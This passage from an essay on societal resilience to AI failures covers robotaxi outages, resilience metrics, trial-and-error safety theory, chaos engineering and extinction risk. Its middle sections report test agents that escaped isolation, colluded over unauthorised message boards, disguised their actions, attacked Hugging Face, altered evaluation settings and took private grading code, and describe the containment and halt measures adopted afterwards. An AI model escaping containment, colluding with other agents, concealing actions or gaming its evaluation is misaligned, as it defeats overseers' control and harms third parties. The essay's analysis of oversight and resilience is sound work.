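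One organization's recovery can also depend on another's. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital might restore its AI system but still have to wait for the laboratory that supplies its test results. Restarting in stages can prevent a second overload. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo returned its cars to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

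Compensation is slower. It needs records of what the AI did and whom it harmed, a rule about who is responsible, and money. Losses are easiest to repair when someone can reverse them. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rerunning an election as an extreme remedy for AI-driven manipulation, and cite reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Reruns can take a long time. Berlin repeated part of its September 2021 federal election in February 2024 because of disorder at polling stations that had nothing to do with AI, and the original result stood until then. Some harms, such as a death caused by a late ambulance, cannot be undone.

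### Changing the system

Waymo began changing its software within days of the blackout. It gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had also improved its ability to bring in extra staff, but it couldn't say how many it had hired.

On 4 July, more than 100,000 people went to see San Francisco's fireworks, and Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cites reports that manual overrides for emergency workers "did not work as designed". Waymo replied that it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Waymo had corrected the cause of the first failure, but its update for dark traffic lights would not have helped much with a huge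 crowd, so its cars could still get stuck in large numbers.

Governments took longer to act. Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. In June, Texas announced rules requiring licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California followed in October with penalties for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That rule would now cover a 40-minute delay like the one in December, but not a 25-minute delay, which could easily be fatal.

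Waymo may also have become quicker to suspend service. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the company did so across the Bay Area on the morning of 18 November 2026. This is closer to what Koopman recommended, but a precautionary suspension becomes more like an outage as more people depend on robotaxis. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets can't be a permanent answer, because a hospital technician may need one to get to work in an emergency.

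### Measuring resilience

A government would like to know how well its country could cope before a serious failure happens. Gandhi and colleagues propose measuring this with their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which sorts indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and a good supply of security specialists.
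- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Other researchers often add transformative capacity, the ability to replace an arrangement with a fundamentally better one. Gandhi and colleagues include it in adaptive capacity.

The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They found some practical gaps, such as weak stockpiles for health emergencies, but couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough because nobody has defined "enough". Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only whether a country is doing better than others. They did not test the framework on AI outages or wrong answers.

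Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, which makes sense because the result would depend on how each component was weighted, and there is little evidence about which weights are right. Suppose one country scores 8 out of 10 for coping and 4 for adaptive capacity, and another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second country scores higher, by 6.5 to 6, but if coping counts double, the first scores higher, by 6.7 to 6. An average can also hide a critical weakness. A country with excellent stockpiles and no way of detecting an outbreak might get a respectable score and still respond too late.

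In 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to assess companies that deploy AI agents, using 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, including how much an agent may do without approval. Four concern coping, including whether users can halt an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the harm it causes. The other eight concern adaptive capacity. Two of those eight count as transformative, including whether the company provides AI tools that strengthen other organisations' defences.

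In a trial on Microsoft, the researchers searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps to sell products, as with security tools. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed and public reporting of incidents. Passage counts alone would have been misleading, because risk thresholds had the most passages of any indicator, with 25, but the researchers found few firm commitments to limits that Microsoft would not cross.

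Waymo shows that a company's documents can be misleading on their own. Before the blackout, it had a hotline for emergency workers, a team of remote assistants and a programme that had trained more than 25,000 first responders. An assessment based on documents would probably have given it a good score for coping. Simons and colleagues suggest testing such scores by checking whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents.

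### What a convincing test would involve

Bengio and colleagues find that current efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. Research on disasters, health and climate suggests that similar measures reduce harm and speed recovery. Bengio and colleagues recommend piloting AI resilience measures, evaluating them and continuing to track the results after wider adoption.

A convincing test would interrupt the AI during real work, without warning most of the staff. A hospital testing whether it could manage without its AI triage service would first set a standard, such as seeing every urgent patient within the usual time for eight hours. Outside observers would then switch the service off and record what happened, and could end the test if a patient was at risk. On another day, they would run a simulation in which the service gave plausible wrong answers, to see how long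 staff took to notice. Several hospitals in the same city should take part at once, because a hospital that copes when only its own service is off may be relying on a neighbour that uses the same AI.

The test should also compare hospitals that drill with hospitals that don't. Suppose 20 of 40 hospitals, chosen at random, hold monthly drills for a year beforehand. If 18 of them stay within the limit and only 11 of the other 20 do, the drills probably helped, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. A single hospital learns less from its own record. Even if its fallback works in 20 tests in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

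Some tests would be much cheaper. Waymo could have sent its remote assistants simulated requests from 800 cars at once and measured the queue without blocking any streets. Mayor Lurie now wants companies to prove that their fleets can handle large incidents, and a test like this, with published results, would be a reasonable start. It would not show whether a country could cope with shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the public doesn't know to what extent existing plans could withstand such a shutdown.

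## Whether small failures prevent large ones

Deliberately switching off a hospital's AI service for a day causes a small failure in the hope of avoiding a larger one. Some theorists go much further and argue that a society becomes safer by letting many small things go wrong, because people learn from errors they could not have foreseen. If so, trying to prevent every minor AI failure could be a mistake. The argument works well where people notice a failure, can undo the damage and then fix the cause. There is much less evidence for the further claim that suppressing small failures makes large ones worse.

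### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that learning from error usually works better. He called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight because it depends on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communication, that people can use against problems nobody predicted.

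Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) sets out the principles behind the argument. Nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do. The same action often brings both safety and harm, so preventing the harm also means losing the safety. A whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice. For example, a government that rescues every failing firm leaves the economy less able to adapt. Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* warns, as Perrow does, that adding safety devices to a nuclear plant can create new dangers.

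An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A country considers 100 new technologies. Ninety would each bring 10 units of benefit, and ten would each do 20 units of harm before someone withdrew them. Allowing all of them yields 900 − 200 = 700. A cautious regulator who blocks the ten harmful ones, but also half of the good ones because they look similar, gets only 450. But if one of the harmful technologies does 1,000 units of harm because nobody can withdraw it, allowing everything yields 900 − 180 − 1,000 = −280, far worse than the cautious regulator's 450.

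Wildavsky accepted such exceptions. He preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) also wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

Trial and error works only when errors are small, visible and reversible, and when people act on them. The harm from asbestos was hard to see at first because the cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure. By then, millions of people had breathed it in.

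The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows why the last condition matters. Four days after it began, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that it refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The history partly supports him, because a smaller error had already revealed the problem. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island. Operators at both plants misunderstood what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water too soon, but the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and came to little harm. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute to share what they learned from one another's mishaps.

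Short has a more basic objection to Wildavsky's inference that the safety benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers because society has grown safer. Governments that monitored public health and acted early may deserve some of the credit for this, and so may basic science, which lets people predict harm without first suffering it.

### Learning without accepting failure

Some organisations can't rely on trial and error because one serious mistake could kill hundreds of people. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study several that seemed to have unusually few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations train constantly, keep backups, let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, and check even very small errors for signs of larger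 problems.

Landau and Chisholm (1995), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Planes already in the air went to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, officers commended the sailor at a ceremony. The crew learned from an error that had damaged nothing, and saw from the commendation that it was safe to report one.

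The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that organisations normally behave like this. He used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory of normal accidents. According to Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan's cases included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a bomber crash at Thule in Greenland, and he used later events, such as a 1973 alert, to see whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

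During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were on their way to the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

At Thule, a backup created the danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar station so the crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the station, the Air Force would have lost contact with both the radar and its backup at once, as in a real attack.

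*Limits of safety*, a summary of Sagan's research, attributes the remaining danger to hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling, and narrow interests that limit what people learn from accidents and near-accidents. In *The limits of safety*, Sagan adds that political manoeuvring and even cover-ups hindered this learning.

It is hard to say which theory such near misses support. The fighters didn't take off, which could mean that the defences worked or that the country was lucky. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The story of the lost tool suggests one reason. The carrier could stop flying because its planes had somewhere else to land and no enemy was attacking. A hospital in the middle of an AI failure may not be able to stop work in the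 same way.

### How suppressing small failures could enlarge large ones

When fire services put out every small fire in a forest, dead wood builds up, and a fire that eventually escapes them has more to burn. Something similar can happen when people treat the absence of failures as a reason to take on more risk.

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent approve refunds of up to $100, and doubles the limit every three months unless something goes wrong. If the agent makes a visible mistake in the third quarter, the firm loses at most $400 and fixes the fault. If staff correct the agent's early mistakes without telling anyone, the limit keeps doubling. It reaches $25,600 after two years, when the same mistake could cost 64 times as much.

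Carreras, Dobson and colleagues built a model in which a power grid behaves rather like this firm. Each simulated day, demand for electricity grows slightly and also varies at random. The model sends power along the available lines. An overloaded line may fail, which shifts its power to other lines and may overload them too. If customers lose power, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Over many simulated years, rising demand pushes the grid towards its limits and these upgrades pull it back. The grid settles at a point where most disturbances do little harm but a few cause very large blackouts. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the system reaches this critical point without anyone intending it.

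In *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson used the model to test ways of preventing blackouts. In one test, they assumed that operators could handle a few overloaded lines, so no line failed until the number of overloads passed a threshold. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. Because there were fewer small blackouts, the simulated engineers made fewer upgrades, and more of the grid was close to its limit when a disturbance did pass the threshold. Other measures could make blackouts of every size rarer but keep the ratio of large to small ones about the same.

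Having fewer small blackouts but more large ones can be a bad trade, even if there are far fewer blackouts overall. If a grid has 20 small blackouts in ten years, costing $10 million each, and one large blackout costing $500 million, the total cost is $700 million. If a new measure cuts the small ones to eight but raises the average number of large ones to 1.5, the total rises to $830 million.

### Tuned for the expected

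The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a different explanation for large failures in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). In their model, designing a system well for expected shocks makes it fragile.

They also used a forest as an example. In a simplified version, a forest has two halves of 1,000 acres each, and 90% of fires start in the western half. The owner can afford enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 20 blocks, and each fire burns one block. With ten blocks in each half, every fire burns 100 acres. The best design has 15 small blocks in the west and five large ones in the east, so the average fire burns only:

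0.9 × 1,000/15 + 0.1 × 1,000/5 = 60 + 20 = 80 acres

If the weather changes and 90% of fires start in the east instead, the average fire burns about 187 acres in the optimised forest and still 100 acres in the evenly divided one.

This account is more troubling than the blackout model for anyone hoping that small failures prevent large ones. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, small fires in the west give no warning about the east, so an owner who learned only from them would put even more firebreaks in the west and make the eventual disaster worse. An AI developer who fixes whichever faults users report most often could be making the same mistake.

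### Evidence from real grids and forests

Real blackouts vary enormously in size, as both accounts predict. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen analysed 15 years of North American records, which list 435 blackouts, and the results led them to question whether self-organised criticality explains this variation. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) also finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way.

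Some simulations don't produce the same pattern. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, note that other studies found only very small or very large blackouts, with little in between. Their own results suggest that the pattern depends more on the network's layout and the rules for how overloaded lines fail than on the physics of electricity.

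Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids*, give a much simpler explanation for the range of blackout sizes. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so losing power in one of them affects far more people. If that is right, preventing small blackouts would not by itself make large ones more likely.

Wildfires offer something closer to an experiment. *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California* (Minnich, 1983) used satellite images to compare similar shrubland on either side of the US-Mexico border. The American side, where firefighters had suppressed fires for decades, had fewer but larger fires. But the two sides may also differ in wind and land use. *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) found that fires in California's shrublands had not grown larger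 since 1910, and that large fires did not depend on old vegetation. Fuel build-up better explains large fires in some dry pine forests, where frequent small fires used to clear the ground.

Aviation is a counterexample. Jet engines fail in flight far less often than they did in the 1960s, and fatal crashes have also become much rarer. Engine makers investigated failures and removed their causes, so risk did not build up unnoticed as small failures declined. The refund firm's staff removed only the symptoms. A regulator has little reason to leave minor AI failures alone in the hope of avoiding major ones, but has good reason to ask whether a fix removed the cause.

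### Breaking software on purpose

Software companies can learn from small failures by causing them on purpose. Around 2010, Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Because any server might shut down at any time, programmers have to write software that keeps working when one does.

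*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes how Netflix turned this into a more careful experiment. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start per second. They predict that a fault won't change it, introduce the fault for a small share of customers, and compare them with a similar group without the fault. If the measure drops, they stop the test and fix the weakness.

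Google has deliberately caused outages for another reason, which is to find out quickly which teams depend too much on a service. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its book on reliability, describes an internal service called Chubby that failed so rarely that other teams began to build systems that could not work without it, and those systems failed when it did. Now, if real faults have not brought Chubby's availability down to its target in a given quarter, Google's engineers take it down themselves for a while. This is perhaps the clearest practical use of the idea that a system can be too reliable. An AI provider could do the same, with notice, for customers who agree to take part.

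Such tests prepare a company mainly for the failures it chooses to cause. On Christmas Eve 2012, a fault in Amazon's cloud service interrupted Netflix for many customers, although Chaos Monkey had been shutting down servers for about two years. Losing one server is a different problem from losing a service that a whole region depends on. Netflix then arranged for other regions to take over if one failed, and began simulating the loss of a region. When another Amazon fault struck in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief interruption.

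Combinations of faults are even harder to cover. A system with 20 parts can lose one of them in 20 ways, two in 190 ways and three in 1,140 ways. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* is about accidents that come from rare combinations of events in well-tested and well-analysed systems. More tests of single faults would not necessarily reveal such combinations.

### The argument for releasing AI gradually

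OpenAI has long used a version of Wildavsky's argument to justify releasing its models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets developers learn from experience. Keeping the technology secret until it was very powerful, he argued, would force society to face all of its problems at once, with no practice.

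Jackson accepts part of this. Experiments with a new technology sometimes fail, so a run of small AI incidents could be a sign that people are learning what they need to know. But Jackson adds that the losses from this learning also matter, and could become more than a firm or even a country can bear.

Mengesha is more doubtful. The institutions that handle nuclear accidents and epidemics learned to coordinate over decades of practice. Mengesha argues that as AI failures become more severe and leave less time to respond, learning this way becomes undesirable or even impossible. The alternative is to learn as much as possible from the failures that do happen and, where possible, to learn without failures, for example through drills.

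The disagreement is partly about whether developers learn to prevent failures faster than failures become more damaging. Suppose the worst fault in a developer's first model would do an average of $1 million of damage a year. Each later model does three times as much damage per failure as the one before, but lessons from the previous model halve the number of failures. Expected damage then grows by half with each release, reaching about $5 million a year by the fifth model, even though the developer has learned a great deal. If each release instead cut failures by three quarters, expected damage would fall by a quarter each time.

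Gradual release also assumes that a developer contains its failures until release. The most serious AI failure of 2026 so far happened during testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the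 test was scored.

Defense One (2026) reports that the agents disguised their actions and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving.

According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. This was the kind of small failure that Wildavsky hoped people would learn from, because it did little damage and was reversible. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the boards at the time. If staff had found them and cut them off, hundreds of agents would have found it much harder to work together in July.

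Redwood Research notes that, after the attack, agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems beyond 13 July, the last day that the investigators examined closely. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of 19 July, when five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change the settings of their evaluation and retrieve private grading code.

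### What changed afterwards

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Isolation had failed again about two months after the break-in, but this time OpenAI halted much more of its work and no comparable attack followed.

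OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more lasting changes. Its most advanced training now runs without any live connection to the internet. Its strongest models continually look for ways out so that engineers can close them, which is deliberate failure testing of the kind Netflix does. The company must review the case that a model is safe before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast for people, but 700 agents each taking one action every five seconds could take 4,900 more actions in that time.

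These measures address the causes more directly than a pause does, so OpenAI seems to have learned from the break-in. But nearly all the public evidence about how well they work comes from OpenAI, and the September failure suggests that its first round of changes was not enough.

Governments have moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case is too new to have changed any rules, but outsiders could still learn from it, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather keep private.

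Wildavsky might have preferred a lawsuit to new regulation. Short explains that Wildavsky valued the older law of personal injury because it applied only after harm had occurred, required proof of fault and fitted the remedy to the case. He objected when courts began to hold people liable without fault, which he thought made the law a form of anticipation. Short replies that the older law also allowed a good deal of callousness in the nineteenth century.

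### Growing used to warnings

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a small failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because rubber seals failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after several earlier flights. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and the damage gradually came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The morning of the accident was much colder than that of any previous launch, and the cold made the rubber less able to seal the joint.

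The space shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster. This record was weaker evidence of safety than it probably seemed. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38%.

AI developers could easily fall into the same habit. If agents often try to get around their restrictions in tests and nothing bad happens, engineers may start to treat the attempts as normal. One protection is to decide in advance how many attempts would justify stopping, and to let someone outside the project enforce that limit. *Challenger*'s managers approved the launch after engineers at the booster's manufacturer had advised against it, so a written limit helps only if the people it binds can't set it aside when it is reached.

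### Failures that nobody shares

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures, such as avoiding embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose 20 firms use the same AI agent and each runs into the same dangerous fault about once a year. If firms report one incident in ten, the first public warning will come after about six months on average. If they report one in a hundred, it will take about five years.

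Pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially since 1976. NASA runs the reporting system, so they don't have to report to the FAA, which can punish them. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

The rules for AI are narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many instructive near misses would fall outside those definitions.

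The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was voluntary, and OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about what they studied, but they could not examine why the company's safeguards had failed. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggests a law requiring AI companies to submit to independent investigation after sufficiently severe incidents, with the kind of access that American air-accident investigators have. Such a law would be most useful for failures that companies don't want outsiders to study.

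### When small failures look different

A developer that fixes every failure it can see may still learn little about the worst ones. Suppose a model has 100 faults, 90 noticeable and 10 hidden, and the developer fixes 81 of the noticeable ones. That removes 90% of the noticeable faults but only 81% of all faults, and 10 of the 19 that remain are hidden. If the hidden faults are the most dangerous, safety could improve by much less than either percentage suggests.

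Weak and strong AI systems may also fail in different ways. An agent that can't conceal its actions leaves evidence that engineers can study. An agent that can conceal them may behave well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage, so years of experience with the weaker agent would be a poor guide to how it would behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were somewhere in between, since they tried to disguise their actions but investigators could still reconstruct much of what they had done. Defense One reports that experts warn future hacks using AI could make this one look quaint. Such attacks might also leave much less evidence.

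### People who did not agree to the experiment

Wildavsky admitted that he was concerned mainly with total benefits and harms, and much less with who received them. Short objects that people whose lives might suffer from someone else's mistakes are unlikely to find much comfort in the promise of a safer society later. He adds the question "How fair is safe enough?" to the familiar one of how safe is safe enough. The same kind of objection can be made on behalf of Hugging Face, which had not volunteered to help OpenAI learn how to contain its agents.

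A defender of trial and error could reply that nobody asks permission of everyone a new drug or a new kind of car might harm, and that most people benefit from the lessons of past accidents. This is reasonable when the risks are small and widely shared, but harder to accept when one company profits from moving quickly and another has to repair the damage from a break-in.

Deliberate testing can avoid much of the problem. Netflix's tests risk annoying its own customers, and a hospital can hold a drill with doctors standing by. A developer could learn much of what OpenAI learned in July, without harming anyone who hadn't agreed to the test, by testing its agents against copies of other companies' systems or against real systems whose owners have agreed and received payment. For failures that allow no second attempt, such tests and drills are almost the only way to learn from experience.

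## AI failures that cannot be repaired

After the break-in at Hugging Face, both companies could still repair the damage, and OpenAI could change how it isolated its agents. After an irrecoverable failure, nobody can make such repairs or changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three kinds of irrecoverable failure. In human extinction, everyone dies. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may survive and even prosper, but they have lost any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it.

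Most disasters, including terrible ones, allow for recovery. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so a financial collapse or a regional war leaves survivors who can adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why the damage would be severe and why intervention, survival and rebuilding would all fail.

Accepting losses makes sense only if someone is left to bear them, so it does not work as a response to an irrecoverable failure. The value of absorbing failures is harder to judge. The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But the ability to absorb a disaster may keep it from killing everyone.

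### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience, which they use in a narrower sense than most writers on AI, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making recovery impossible. The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is then:

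*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it kills the survivors if it becomes global. If each is 0.1, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three halves the chance of extinction, to one in two thousand.

Reducing any one factor reduces the risk by the same proportion. Suppose *c* is 0.1, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.02, so the risk is again one in a thousand. Taking one percentage point off *e* halves the risk, while taking one point off *g* reduces it by only 2%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which factor we can halve the most times with a given budget. With a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 whatever anyone does after the impact, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food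 supplies. With most other risks, the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest, so a large budget should cover all three.

On this account, ordinary resilience also indirectly reduces the risk of extinction. A society that has just suffered one global catastrophe has weaker defences against the next, so two in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither could alone. Mengesha makes the related point that if institutions can't learn from failures and respond to them together, governments have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

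### When one cause defeats every layer

If the first example also includes a 1% chance of a single cause that gets past all three layers, the risk of extinction rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, eleven times the original risk. Halving one of the ordinary factors then lowers the risk only to about 0.0105, a reduction of less than 5%.

The formula still holds, but *e* rises from 0.1 to about 0.55 because about half of the global catastrophes in this example would come from the single cause. An estimate of *e* based on pandemics and wars would be far too optimistic.

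A superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people at almost everything, could cause a failure that cannot be repaired if it were hostile. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an actor who wants to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate the survivors' plans and work against them. Their examples include an AI agent of this kind, though they call it more speculative than the others. They also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between the layers of defence.

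The prevention layer can also have shared weaknesses. AI companies increasingly describe their safety work as defence in depth, in which several imperfect techniques back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025) warn in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that common-cause failures could weaken these techniques, as they weaken ordinary backups. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures always coincided.

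Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that developers won't use a safety technique that makes their systems perform worse. Another is that capabilities suddenly jump beyond the level a technique can handle. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses, but that some have different enough weaknesses to be worth pursuing for that reason. Their analysis is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often the techniques would fail together in a highly capable system.

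They advise favouring techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if they are less reliable. Suppose a developer's main technique fails 10% of the time. Adding a second technique that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one does, lowers the combined failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 2%.

### The case for resilience over restriction

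The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that resilience should be the main defence against catastrophic risks from AI. One of their reasons is that nobody knows how AI will develop. Drastic measures to control a superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet, whereas better-defended hospitals and power grids would be useful in either case.

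In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor compared restricting AI with nuclear non-proliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Non-proliferation was enormously expensive, but inspectors could enforce it to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and its basic methods are widely known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

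Each of these steps would give officials more power over what people may build, publish and study. The US government once sought similar power over encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

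Narayanan and Kapoor also consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a country that had relied on keeping them scarce would have few other defences. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws surpassed people years ago and were free for anyone to use. Defenders adopted them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

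Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to be painless. In the early days of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-driven attacks, and they accept that restricting access might help for a short time. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. That is a serious problem for their proposal, because it depends on those defences being built.

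### The case that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worry about human extinction. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that current methods would very probably give it the wrong ones. MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, and calls for an aggressive policy response to prevent it.

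Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they don't think people could learn from mistakes here. In a passage that Adler quotes in a review of the book, they argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, while systems are still too weak to win. After that, the ideas have to work "on the first try". If they are right, then in terms of the three layers, *g* and *e* would both be close to 1, so only prevention would be worth much.

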